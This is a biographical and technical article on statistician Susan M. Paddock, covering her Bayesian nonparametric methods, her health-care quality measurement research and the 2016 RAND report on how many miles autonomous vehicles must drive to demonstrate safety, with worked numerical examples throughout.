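# Susan M. Paddock, statistician at RAND and NORC

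## Training at Minnesota and Duke, and early work on Bayesian methods

Susan M. Paddock is an American statistician who spent about two decades at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research organization. Since 2019 she has held senior posts at NORC at the University of Chicago, a social research organization. People who work on AI mostly know her from "Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report she wrote with Nidhi Kalra on how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they are safe. Most of her work is on other subjects, and she began with the theory of Bayesian statistics.

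Paddock earned a bachelor's degree in biostatistics and mathematics from the University of Minnesota in 1994, then a master's degree (1997) and a doctorate (1999) in statistics from Duke University, according to her candidate statement for an office in the American Statistical Association. Mike West advised her dissertation, *Randomized Polya Trees: Bayesian Nonparametrics for Multivariate Data Analysis*, according to the Duke department's list of doctoral graduates.

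### Bayesian inference and nonparametric models

Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, called the prior, and updates it with data to get the posterior distribution. When the unknown quantity is a proportion p, such as the share of observations that fall in the left half of some range, the usual prior is a Beta(a,b) distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Beta(1,1) is flat, so every value of p between 0 and 1 starts out equally plausible.

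If 7 of 10 observations fall on the left, the probability of that result for a given p is proportional to p^7 × (1−p)^3. Because the prior is flat, the posterior is proportional to the same expression, which makes it a Beta(8,4) distribution. In general, the analyst adds the two counts to the prior's two parameters. The mean of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a+b), so the estimate is 8/12, or about 0.67, slightly closer to one half than the raw share of 0.70. The posterior's standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty in p, is about 0.13. With 700 of 1,000 observations on the left, it would be about 0.014.

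Statisticians often need to estimate a whole distribution rather than a single number. A parametric model fixes the distribution's shape in advance, for instance as a bell curve, and leaves only the center and spread to estimate. If the real data have two peaks, a bell curve will not fit them, however much data there is. A nonparametric model does not assume a fixed shape. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference*, Müller and Mitra argue for this flexibility with examples from density estimation, clustering and regression that are hard for standard parametric methods.

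A Bayesian who works this way needs a prior over distributions. Wong and Ma (2010), in *Optional Pólya tree and Bayesian inference*, restate two requirements that the statistician Thomas Ferguson formulated for such a prior in the 1970s. The prior should cover a wide set of possible distributions, and the posterior should be manageable to calculate. Ferguson's own proposal, the Dirichlet process, meets both requirements. But it generates distributions that put all their probability on separate points and so have no density, which makes it unsuitable as a direct model for a smooth quantity such as height or income. Polya trees are a broader family that includes the Dirichlet process as a special case and can also produce distributions with densities. Lavine (1992), in *Some Aspects of Polya Tree Distributions for Statistical Modelling*, defined them, discussed how to choose their parameters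 and showed how to build a tree around any predictive distribution the analyst wants.

### How a Polya tree works

A Polya tree splits the range of the data in two, then splits each part in two, and so on. At each split, an observation goes left with an unknown probability, which has a Beta prior independent of those at the other splits. The probability of landing in a small interval is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it.

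Suppose the range from 0 to 1 is first split at 0.5, with a Beta(1,1) prior. If 7 of 10 observations fall in the left half, that half gets probability (1 + 7)/(2 + 10), or 8/12. The same arithmetic describes an urn that starts with one "left" ball and one "right" ball and gains a matching ball with each observation. Statisticians call this a Pólya urn, and the Pólya tree is named after it.

The next level works the same way. If the left half is split at 0.25 and 5 of its 7 observations lie below that point, the posterior for that branch is Beta(6,3), with mean 6/9. The first quarter of the range then has probability 8/12 × 6/9, or about 0.44. The posterior is another Polya tree with updated parameters, so no simulation is necessary. Awaya and Ma (2020), in *Hidden Markov Pólya trees for high-dimensional distributions*, note that the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number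 of observations.

In practice, the analyst stops at some depth and spreads the probability evenly within each of the smallest intervals. Such finite trees are still used. *Environmental Effects on Galaxy Evolution* (2025) uses one to model the properties of galaxies, and *Posterior consistency of Pólya trees for deconvolution under the linear model* (2026) splits intervals at their midpoints with a Beta(1,1) prior at each split, as in this example.

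A tree that continues forever yields a density only if its Beta parameters grow quickly with depth. A common choice is to set them to the square of the depth. The prior at the third level is then Beta(9,9), which has the same weight as 18 observations split evenly. If seven of ten real observations fell on the left, the estimate would move only from 0.5 to 16/28, or 0.57. Wong and Ma object that parameters this large severely limit how well the model can follow the data within small intervals.

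The problem Paddock addressed appears even in a tree with a single split. Density is probability divided by width, so the estimate in the example is 0.67/0.5 = 1.33 on the left half and 0.33/0.5 = 0.67 on the right. It drops by half at 0.5, even if the data don't change there. If the analyst had split at 0.6 instead, and 8 of the 10 observations lay below that point, the same prior would give a density of 1.25 below 0.6 and 0.63 above it. Moving the split alone would nearly double the estimate at 0.55, from 0.67 to 1.25.

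Deeper trees have more of these jumps, which can affect conclusions as well as the look of a graph. Awaya and Ma report that when analysts use Polya trees to test hypotheses, small shifts in the split points sometimes substantially change the strength of the evidence.

### Randomized Polya trees

Paddock published the method from her dissertation in the journal *Statistica Sinica* as *Randomized Polya tree models for nonparametric Bayesian inference* (Paddock, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2003). Her three co-authors all had ties to Duke. Mike West was her adviser, and Fabrizio Ruggeri had completed his doctorate there in 1994 under Michael Lavine.

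The randomized tree keeps the nested splits and the Beta priors but "jitters" the split points, so each observation comes from a tree with slightly different split points but the same branch probabilities. Predicting a new observation involves averaging over the possible split positions, which smooths the jumps.

In a simplified calculation, the left branch probability stays at 8/12, but the split is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. A point at 0.3 is always to the left of the split and has an average density of about 1.35, while a point at 0.7 is always to the right and averages about 0.68. A point at 0.5 falls on each side half the time, and its average density is about 0.91. The curve now slopes down continuously between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of dropping abruptly as it did with the ordinary tree. A wider band would make the slope gentler, but it would also blur any real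 edge in the data.

Random split points make the computation harder. An observation at 0.45 goes left if its split is at 0.5 and right if its split is at 0.42, so the analyst no longer knows the counts to add to the Beta parameters. Markov chain Monte Carlo solves this by approximating the posterior with a long series of random draws. Once a draw has fixed the split points, every observation has a definite branch and the ordinary update applies. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification*, a thesis that singles out randomized trees for mention, describes a sampler that uses this step. Paddock and her co-authors developed some of the theory, worked through the computational issues and applied the method to data analyses and prediction problems.

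Other statisticians have tried different solutions to the same problem. Hanson and Johnson (2002) and Hanson (2006) placed the splits at fixed quantiles of a parametric distribution, such as a bell curve, and put a prior on that distribution's parameters. Averaging over the parameters therefore averages over different positions for the splits. Awaya and Ma point out that all the splits move together, so no single split can adjust to a local feature of the data, and that the approach works best when the true distribution is close to the chosen parametric one. Nieto-Barajas and Müller's "rubbery Polya tree" (2012) keeps the splits fixed but correlates the branch probabilities within each level, which evens out the differences between neighboring intervals.

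Awaya and Ma acknowledge that all of these methods, including Paddock's, reduce the sensitivity to split points when there are few variables. But they object that the methods are hard to apply to even a handful of variables at once, and that the Monte Carlo sampling they generally require can itself be sensitive to split points. The first objection matters because the dissertation that began this line of work had "multivariate data analysis" in its title.

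Later methods mostly use the data to help choose the splits. In Wong and Ma's "optional Polya tree," the model can stop dividing a region or choose which variable to cut. They tested it on simulated data from two narrow blocks, one between 0.230 and 0.232 and the other between 0.233 and 0.235. Their method found the edges of both with 500 observations. A standard Polya tree needed thousands, and its estimate was still spiky at 100,000. They did not include the randomized tree in this comparison. The cuts in their method still had to fall at midpoints, so the results still depended somewhat on the partition. Awaya and Ma removed that restriction by also putting a prior on the position of each cut. Their algorithm handles problems with up to 100 variables, and they applied it to a set of more than 200,000 cell measurements with 19 variables.

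Later theoretical work supports the intuition behind jittering. A single tree with fixed splits gives a step-shaped estimate, and steps approximate smooth curves poorly. Randrianarisoa (2020), in *Smoothing and adaptation of shifted Pólya Tree ensembles*, proved that averaging many shifted copies of a Pólya tree solves this problem. As the sample grows, the averaged estimate approaches a smooth density at the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, however smooth the density is. The theorem does not cover Paddock's model, because his shifts follow a regular grid and hers are random, but the mechanism is very similar.

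Moving the splits also helps when the true density has jumps. If it has a single jump at 1/3, a tree that always splits at midpoints would need infinitely many levels to represent it, because repeated halving never places a split at 1/3. In *Sufficient digits and density estimation*, Beraha and Møller (2025) give this as a reason to make the interval lengths random.

### Multiple imputation with Polya trees

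A year before the *Statistica Sinica* paper appeared, Paddock published *Bayesian nonparametric multiple imputation of partially observed data with ignorable nonresponse* in *Biometrika* (Paddock, 2002). She used Polya trees to fill gaps in a dataset. She was the sole author and had moved to RAND by then.

Discarding every incomplete record wastes data and can bias the results. If the analyst instead fills each gap with one best guess, later calculations treat that guess as observed data. In multiple imputation, the analyst fills in the missing data several times with plausible values, analyzes each completed dataset and then combines the answers. Suppose five completed datasets give averages of 50, 52, 49, 51 and 53, each with a sampling variance of 4. The combined estimate is their mean, 51, and the variance of the five averages around it is 2.5. The standard formula multiplies 2.5 by 1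 + 1/5 and adds the result to the sampling variance, for a total of 7. The standard error is therefore about 2.6, compared with the 2.0 an analyst would have reported from only one completed dataset.

The method in the *Biometrika* paper assumes that the data are "missing at random". Despite the name, this means that, given the observed data, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself, so the gaps need not be haphazard. In a survey of colleges, for example, some might leave out their students' average test scores. The assumption can hold even if public colleges leave them out more often than private ones, provided the survey records which colleges are public. It fails if, among otherwise similar colleges, those with low scores are more likely to leave them out. When the assumption holds and the process that causes the gaps shares no parameters with the model for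 the data, statisticians call the nonresponse "ignorable" because they can leave that process out of the model.

To fill the gaps, the analyst must draw plausible values from a distribution. If the analyst assumes a bell curve and the real data form two clusters, many of the filled-in values will land in the empty space between them. A Polya tree, which is a nonparametric model, can follow the clusters. Suppose that two variables, each split into low and high, give four boxes with estimated probabilities of 0.4 for low-low, 0.1 for low-high, 0.1 for high-low and 0.4 for high-high. A college with a low value on the first variable and a missing value on the second must belong to low-low or low-high, so the missing value is low with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent. The analyst picks between the two boxes with those odds, draws a value within the chosen box, and repeats the process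 for each completed dataset.

Paddock's method allows any pattern of missing data, so two colleges can each lack a figure that the other reports. She compared it with existing approaches and illustrated it with data on U.S. colleges and universities.

The number of boxes limits the method in practice. *Projected Pólya Tree* (2019) cites the *Biometrika* paper among several ways to divide a space of more than one variable. It halves both of its two variables at each level, which gives 4 boxes at the first level, 16 at the second and 64 at the third. With ten variables, the same scheme would produce 1,024 boxes after one round of cuts, and many of them would be empty in a dataset of ordinary size. A flexible model also cannot correct a wrong assumption about why scores are missing. If colleges with low scores are withholding them, no one can detect this from the observed data alone, and the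 tree will fill in scores that are too high.

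## Health research and statistical methods at RAND

Paddock worked at RAND until she moved to NORC in May 2019. She led the RAND Statistics Group from 2008 to 2013 and was a senior statistician when she left, according to NORC's *Susan Paddock Named Executive Vice President and Chief Statistician* (2019). Between 2007 and 2013 she was an associate editor and then an area editor of the *Annals of Applied Statistics*, according to her candidate statement.

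Most of her papers from this period are about health care. Her NORC staff profile, *Susan Paddock*, lists quality of care, Medicare payment policy, treatment for behavioral health problems and veterans' care among her subjects. A RAND list of its statisticians' publications from 2016 and 2017 includes papers she co-wrote on cost and quality in physician organizations, and on whether measures of good care are associated with mortality among people with opioid use disorders. The list also includes the journal version of the vehicle report.

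### Hierarchical models, shrinkage and reliability

Insurers and governments in the United States rate hospitals and doctors on results such as the share of patients readmitted soon after leaving the hospital. A hospital with few patients can get a very good or very bad score by chance. Statisticians handle this with a hierarchical model, which estimates all the hospitals' rates together. Its two levels describe how true rates vary from one hospital to another and how each hospital's observed rate varies by chance around its true rate.

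Suppose that the average readmission rate is 10 percent and that hospitals' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The variance between hospitals is then 0.02², or 0.0004. Each patient either returns or doesn't, which gives a patient-level variance of 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. Averaging over n patients reduces this to 0.09/n. The reliability of a quality measure is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. Healthcare Economist's *How do you measure whether a quality measure is reliable?* gives the standard formula, which divides the variance between providers by the total variance:

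reliability = 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.09/n)

With 25 patients, the reliability is 0.0004/0.0040, or 0.10. With 900 patients it is 0.0004/0.0005, or 0.80.

Suppose a hospital with 25 patients and a hospital with 900 patients both have readmission rates of 20 percent, 10 points above the average. The model keeps 10 percent of that gap for the small hospital and 80 percent for the large one, so its estimates are 11 and 18 percent. This adjustment toward the average is called shrinkage. Adding 225 imaginary patients with the average readmission rate to each hospital's data would give the same estimates. For the small hospital, (5 + 22.5)/(25 + 225) is 11 percent. The imaginary patients play the same role as the parameters of a Beta prior.

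Reviewers at the National Quality Forum, which evaluated American quality measures, have used 0.7 as the minimum acceptable reliability. In this example, a hospital would need 525 patients to reach it.

### Individual values, ranks and the overall distribution

Shrinkage minimizes the average squared error in estimates of individual rates, but the shrunken estimates describe the hospitals as a group poorly. Among 1,000 hospitals with 25 patients each, if all the distributions are treated as bell curves, about 23 have true rates above 14 percent. The observed rates are much more spread out than the true ones, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and about 260 of them exceed 14 percent. The shrunken estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, and practically none exceed 14 percent. A regulator using either set would miscount the hospitals with a serious problem.

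Ranking hospitals is a separate difficulty because they differ in size. *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2006), which Paddock co-authored, explains that ranking the raw rates tends to put small hospitals at the top and bottom, since their rates vary most by chance. Ranking hospitals by a statistical test of whether each differs from the average tends to put large ones there, because a test can detect even a small difference when there are many patients.

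Another calculation gives the ranks with the smallest average squared error. For each hospital, the analyst starts with 1 and adds the probabilities that its true rate is at least as high as each of the other hospitals' rates. If hospital A has a 70 percent chance of a higher rate than B and an 80 percent chance of a higher rate than C, its expected rank is 1 + 0.7 + 0.8, or 2.5 out of 3. The analyst then orders the hospitals by expected rank.

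Even these ranks are not the best for every purpose. Suppose a regulator wants to inspect the worst tenth of hospitals, in this example those with true rates above about 12.6 percent. The small hospital that recorded 20 percent has an estimated rate of 11 percent. A hospital with 900 patients that recorded 12 percent has an estimated rate of 11.6 percent, so it ranks slightly worse. But the small hospital's estimate is much more uncertain, so that hospital has about a one in five chance of being in the worst tenth, compared with about one in seven for the large hospital. Lin and colleagues proved that ranking by this probability minimizes the number of hospitals on the wrong side of the cutoff.

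Lin and colleagues also warn that even the best possible ranks can be poor. If every hospital in the example had 25 patients and the regulator picked the tenth that looked worst, only about 22 percent of those picked would truly be in the worst tenth. With 900 patients each, the figure would be about 68 percent. They tried their methods on mortality data from the United States Renal Data System, and they recommend that analysts always publish a measure of how well the ranks perform.

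An agency that published separate figures for hospitals' rates, their ranks and the overall distribution would confuse people, especially if the figures disagreed. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006), in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models*, therefore worked on triple-goal estimates, a compromise that Shen and Louis had proposed in 1998. Each hospital gets a single number, and together the numbers estimate the rates reasonably well, give good ranks and have the right spread. The analyst first estimates the distribution of true rates and the ranks separately, then assigns evenly spaced percentiles of the distribution to the hospitals in order of rank. For four hospitals and a bell curve with a mean of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the estimates would be 7.7, 9.4, 10.6 and 12.3 percent.

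This approach depends more on the assumed shape of the distribution than ordinary shrinkage does, though the shape matters for shrinkage too. In the example, a true rate of 18 percent would be four standard deviations above the average, which almost never happens with a bell curve. An analyst who saw such a hospital might reasonably suspect a separate cluster of bad hospitals. If there is one, the model is pulling this hospital's estimate too far toward the average.

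Paddock and her co-authors responded by replacing the bell curve with nonparametric distributions, the subject of her doctoral work. They found that the choice of distribution hardly affected the conclusions when there was plenty of information about each provider, but could affect them a lot when there was less. The nonparametric versions protected against a wrong assumption and lost very little precision when the bell curve was correct. That is a good argument for using them by default, at least where the extra computation is practical.

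Paddock and Louis returned to the overall distribution in 2011, in *Percentile-based empirical distribution function estimates for performance evaluation of healthcare providers*. A cutoff such as "the best 10 percent" is an estimate, and they wanted to show how uncertain it is. Their method draws a full set of plausible true rates from the posterior distribution, sorts them and takes the percentile of interest. Repeating this many times gives a range for the cutoff. Someone who treats the cutoff as exact will be too confident about which providers fall on each side.

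### Ratings of individual doctors

A doctor usually has far fewer patients than a hospital, and a given quality measure applies to only some of them. In *Misclassification Risk of Tier-Based Physician Quality Performance Systems*, Adams and Paddock (2016) estimated how often these small numbers would put a doctor in the wrong tier. They used 2010 Medicare claims for patients in Florida and New York to score 23,085 doctors on care for colorectal cancer, glaucoma and diabetes. They estimated the reliability of each score with a model in which doctors' true rates follow a Beta distribution, and calculated error rates for three ways of dividing doctors into two tiers.

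The share of doctors placed in the wrong tier ranged from 8.6 to 25.7 percent under one system, 6.4 to 22.8 percent under another and 4.5 to 21.7 percent under the third. In the worst case under the second system, only 10.5 percent of the doctors truly below the threshold were placed in the lower tier, so an insurer steering patients toward the upper tier would screen out few of the weaker doctors. In the worst case under the third, only 34.7 percent of those truly above the threshold were placed in the upper tier, so the insurer would pass over most of the good ones. All of these rates depend on the model, because nobody can observe a doctor's true performance.

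Reliability is harder to calculate for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a diabetic patient had a blood test. In *Defining and estimating the reliability of physician quality measures* (2020; journal issue 2021), Hwang, Adams and Paddock compared the definitions and estimators in use. They assumed a hierarchical logistic model, in which doctors' quality follows a bell curve on the log-odds scale, the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of a "yes". This keeps every probability between 0 and 1. But the variance between doctors is then in log-odds, while the scores are percentages, so the analyst has to convert one to the other.

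Two of the conversions average over the whole range of doctors, one by numerical integration and the other by random simulation. A third, the delta method, uses a straight-line approximation around the average doctor. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* (2024) describes it as the easiest to use but potentially inaccurate when samples are small or doctors differ widely. For example, if the average doctor's rate is 10 percent and the standard deviation in log-odds is 1, the delta method gives a standard deviation between doctors of 9 percentage points, while averaging over the whole range gives about 11.

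In simulations, Hwang and colleagues found important differences between the estimators, especially when doctors had few patients. They then showed the practical consequences using two Medicare measures for doctors in Florida. A rule requiring a reliability of 0.7 therefore means little unless it also specifies how to calculate it. A later paper, *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures*, notes that the organizations that develop and endorse measures still use several methods and disagree about how to interpret them.

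### Group therapy with rolling admission

Paddock's work on addiction treatment led her to another problem with grouped data. Many therapy groups use rolling admission, admitting new clients whenever there is space, so their membership keeps changing. An analyst therefore cannot simply treat each group as a unit, the way they could treat the patients in a hospital.

In *Analysis of rolling group therapy data using conditionally autoregressive priors*, Paddock, Hunter and colleagues (2011) give an example in which client A leaves a therapy group after the first session and client F joins at the second, so the two never meet. If A was disruptive, clients who attended both sessions may bring the bad mood to the second, where it can affect F. The outcomes of A and F are therefore related, and an analyst who treats them as independent will overestimate how much information the data hold.

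Many researchers had ignored the groups. Others had adjusted the standard errors afterward, but this is reliable only when there are many separate groups, and studies of rolling groups often have between one and four.

Paddock and her co-authors gave each session its own effect on the clients' scores. Part of the effect is independent of the other sessions. The rest has a conditionally autoregressive prior, which statisticians also use to smooth disease rates on maps. Before considering the session's own data, the model sets its expected effect to the average of its neighbors' effects. If the sessions before and after it raised scores by 1 and 2 points, its expected effect is 1.5 points. This is like shrinkage, but toward nearby sessions instead of the overall average. "Nearby" can mean consecutive in time, or it can depend on the proportion of clients that two sessions share.

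They applied the model to the BRIGHT study, in which addiction counselors in Los Angeles County delivered group cognitive behavioral therapy for depression. This therapy teaches people to change the thoughts and habits that keep them depressed. The clients were in residential treatment for alcohol or drug use and had persistent depressive symptoms. The program's 16 sessions ran over eight weeks in four modules, and clients could join at the start of any module. Of the 140 clients assigned to the therapy, 132 attended at least once. Four separate rolling groups met for a total of 245 sessions.

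Clients filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, at every other session. The analysts treated the scores for the sessions in between as missing at random, which is a safe assumption because the study's schedule caused the gaps.

Depression scores fell by an average of 0.92 points per week, or 7.4 points over eight weeks, enough to move a client down at least one category of severity. Every version of the model showed a decline. However, the analysis covered only clients in the therapy, so it can't separate the therapy's effect from that of residential treatment or time. Clients were also chosen for their high scores, and some would probably have improved anyway.

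The 27 percent of clients who attended fewer than half of the sessions started with worse scores, averaging 17.8 points compared with 14.7 for the others. They also improved faster, by 1.62 points per week compared with 0.86. By the fourth week, both groups were at about 11.3. Paddock and her co-authors suggest that some clients leave once they feel well enough, which would mean that leaving early is not always a sign of failure.

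In simulations based on BRIGHT, models that ignored the sessions understated the uncertainty about clients' initial scores. In one scenario, the standard deviation was 0.083, compared with 0.113 under the new model. For the weekly change, which was the main question, the difference was only 2 to 3 percent. Early departures mattered much more. When the simulated clients who left early followed a different course, models that ignored this estimated a weekly decline of 0.21 to 0.31 points, when the true decline was 0.50. On the real data, allowing for such differences made the interval for the weekly change 60 percent wider and barely improved the fit, so the researchers preferred the simpler version.

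Paddock continued to work on this problem for a decade. With Terrance Savitsky, she wrote *Bayesian nonparametric hierarchical modeling for multiple membership data in grouped attendance interventions* (2013), which deals with depression scores that reflect all the modules a client attended. A simple model adds a client effect to the combined effects of those modules and assumes the two are independent. Savitsky and Paddock relaxed this assumption with a version of the Dirichlet process, so that the distribution of client effects could depend on the modules attended.

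In 2017 she and Lane Burgette published *Bayesian models for semicontinuous outcomes in rolling admission therapy groups* in *Psychological Methods*. A semicontinuous outcome is zero for many people and a positive amount for the rest. Alcohol consumption after treatment is a typical example, because some clients stop drinking completely. A single bell curve fits such data badly. Another paper on group therapy, published in December 2021, concerns causal inference when one client's treatment can affect another's outcome.

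### Medicare Advantage star ratings

Paddock also studied what happens when an agency stops using a quality measure. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for people on Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for older people. The agency that runs Medicare rates each plan from one to five stars and publishes the ratings for consumers. Since 2012 it has also paid plans bonuses based on their stars, totaling more than $3 billion a year.

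The agency sometimes drops a measure from the ratings. It still monitors the measure and publishes the results on its website, but they no longer affect bonuses or appear where consumers compare plans. Reid, Kommareddi and colleagues, including Paddock, used these results in *Does Removing Financial Incentives Lead to Declines in Performance?* (2021) to study whether plans' performance declines once both incentives are gone. Earlier studies of payments to doctors and hospitals had mixed results, and no one had examined the question for these plans.

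They used a controlled interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend afterward and subtracts any shift in a comparison series that the change did not affect. Suppose scores on a dropped measure had been rising by 2 points a year and then rose by only 1. If the comparison series slowed from 2 points to 1.5 over the same period, the estimated effect of dropping the measure would be a loss of 0.5 points a year. An analyst who looked only at the dropped measure would attribute the whole slowdown to its removal. The estimate can still be wrong if something else affected only the dropped measure at the same time.

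Evidence from Britain suggests that the concern is justified. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, a systematic review of a scheme that pays family doctors, found that recorded quality fell after incentives ended, often by at least as much as it had risen when they began. Some of that drop may reflect changes in record-keeping rather than care. The British scheme also paid medical practices directly, whereas the American bonuses go to insurers, who can only influence what doctors do.

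In April 2026 the agency decided to remove 11 measures, some of them because most plans score about the same, according to Healthcare Brew's *What does a star system makeover mean for Medicare Advantage?* (2026). The reliability formula supports removing measures for that reason. If the standard deviation of true rates in the hospital example were 1 percentage point instead of 2, reliability with 900 patients would fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

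### Honors

In 2013 the American Statistical Association elected Paddock a fellow, and its Health Policy Statistics Section gave her its mid-career award. NORC also reports, without giving titles, that one of her articles was among the ten most read in *Health Affairs* in 2015 and another was article of the year in *Medical Care Research and Review* in 2020.

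## The 2016 RAND report on test-driving autonomous vehicles

When RAND published "Driving to Safety" in April 2016, Google's fleet of 55 autonomous cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The cars had been in 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries and none of which were fatal. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. At that rate, 1.3 million miles would result in 0.014 deaths on average, so the absence of deaths in Google's record was hardly evidence that its cars were safe.

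Paddock wrote *Driving to Safety* with Nidhi Kalra, also at RAND, who was the first author. They asked how many miles of test-driving would be enough. Their best-known answer, 275 million miles, had already appeared in a February 2016 RAND commentary, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* *Transportation Research Part A* accepted its version of the paper, *Driving to safety* (2016), in September.

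### Driving without a death

The simplest case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death, the probability of driving n such miles in a row is R^n. The confidence level C is 1 − R^n, and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At the human death rate, R is 0.9999999891, and for 95 percent confidence n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

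Here, 95 percent confidence means that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. On average, it would have three deaths over that distance. The formula gives 64 million miles at 50 percent confidence, a level carmakers sometimes use for components, and 422 million at 99 percent.

Kalra and Paddock call their figure of 275 million miles a lower bound, since real fleets will have failures. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would drive that far without a death only 22 percent of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate would do so 74 percent of the time.

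They also give a general formula that allows for failures. With one death, the requirement rises from 275 million to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. A company that plans for 275 million miles can't extend the test to 435 million after a death, because that gives it a second chance to pass. A fleet no safer than human drivers would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

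### Measuring the death rate and comparing it with human drivers

A record without deaths gives only an upper limit on the death rate, so a tester has to count deaths to estimate the rate itself. If x people die, the count has a standard deviation of about √x, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96√x on either side, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. For a margin of 20 percent, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which would take the 100-car fleet about 400 years.

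Kalra and Paddock then asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is safer than human drivers. Suppose its true death rate, λ, is 20 percent below the human rate, H. The formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 sets a 5 percent limit on the chance of wrongly declaring the fleet safer. The 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it exists, which is called its statistical power. The result is about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet. Detecting an improvement of only 5 percent would take 215 billion miles.

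People sometimes quote a lower figure from the report, 5 billion miles, which leaves out the 0.842. In 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 43. The fleet passes the test only if its death count plus 1.645 times the square root of that count is below 54. An average result of 43 deaths gives 43 plus 10.8, almost exactly 54, so a fleet that really is 20 percent safer would fail about half the time. Kalra and Paddock state this limitation and give the 11 billion figure to address it.

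Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so estimating their rates takes fewer miles of test-driving. The benchmarks in this table are rates for human drivers per 100 million miles.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
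| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

### Problems with the formulas

The formula for comparing a fleet with human drivers approximates the number of deaths with a bell curve. Kalra and Paddock reserve this approximation for cases with more than 30 expected failures, but they also apply it to large improvements, where far fewer would be expected. The formula implies 99 expected deaths for an improvement of 20 percent, 30 for 31 percent, and 0.4 for 80 percent.

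The results for large improvements are therefore too low. For a fleet that is 80 percent safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million required even with no deaths. An exact calculation with the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, gives about 578 million miles, with at most two deaths allowed. The error is much smaller for a 20 percent improvement, where the exact answer is about 13 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Correcting the approximation strengthens Kalra and Paddock's case, since the 100-car fleet would need 26 years to drive 578 million miles.

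A mismatch in the benchmark has the opposite effect, making the mileage estimates too high. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project, gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has been in one crash in 100 miles. A small test fleet almost always crashes with someone else's car, so the fair benchmark is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, the average police-reported crash in the United States involved about 1.8 vehicles. Kalra and Paddock used the number of crashes, so the 65 million miles in the table should be closer to 37 million. Their death and injury figures have the same problem, though the correction may be different.

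They also treated the human rates as known and fixed, which makes the test easier to pass. But drivers fail to report many crashes, and the death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A test that takes centuries would therefore compare the cars with an outdated human death rate.

### A Bayesian version

Although Paddock trained as a Bayesian, the vehicle report uses standard frequentist methods, which don't account for what engineers believe before the test. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues reworked the problem using conservative Bayesian inference.

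Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, and with so few deaths the choice of prior can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues' method requires much less information. In their example, engineers state only how confident they are that the car has reached a design goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favorable conclusion.

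Suppose the engineers start out 90 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the car has never killed anyone, the least favorable prior puts the remaining 10 percent on a death rate just above the human one. To reach 95 percent confidence, the engineers need odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply their odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Miles without a death are slightly more likely with the safer car, and after n miles the odds grow by a factor of e^(n × 1.079 × 10⁻⁸), where 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ is the difference between the two death rates per mile. The factor reaches 2.11 at 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the engineers start with only 10 percent confidence, they need 476 million miles.

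The 69 million miles only raise confidence from 90 to 95 percent, so most of the case for the car's safety has to come from other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations and simple backup systems, such as one that stops the car safely, which are easier to verify than machine learning. That seems reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify 90 percent confidence in a hundredfold improvement for a new kind of vehicle.

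A flat Beta(1,1) prior gives the same answer as Kalra and Paddock's formula to within a mile. But this prior implies an average of one death every two miles, far more than any engineer would expect from a car they are about to test, which is a good reason to look for a better prior.

The number of miles required under the Bayesian method grows quickly once deaths occur. With 43 deaths and 90 percent initial confidence, the engineers would need 79 billion miles to show that the death rate is at least 20 percent below the human one. With a flat prior, they would need 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues also compare their result with Kalra and Paddock's 5 billion, but that figure is for showing only that the rate is below the human one by any amount.

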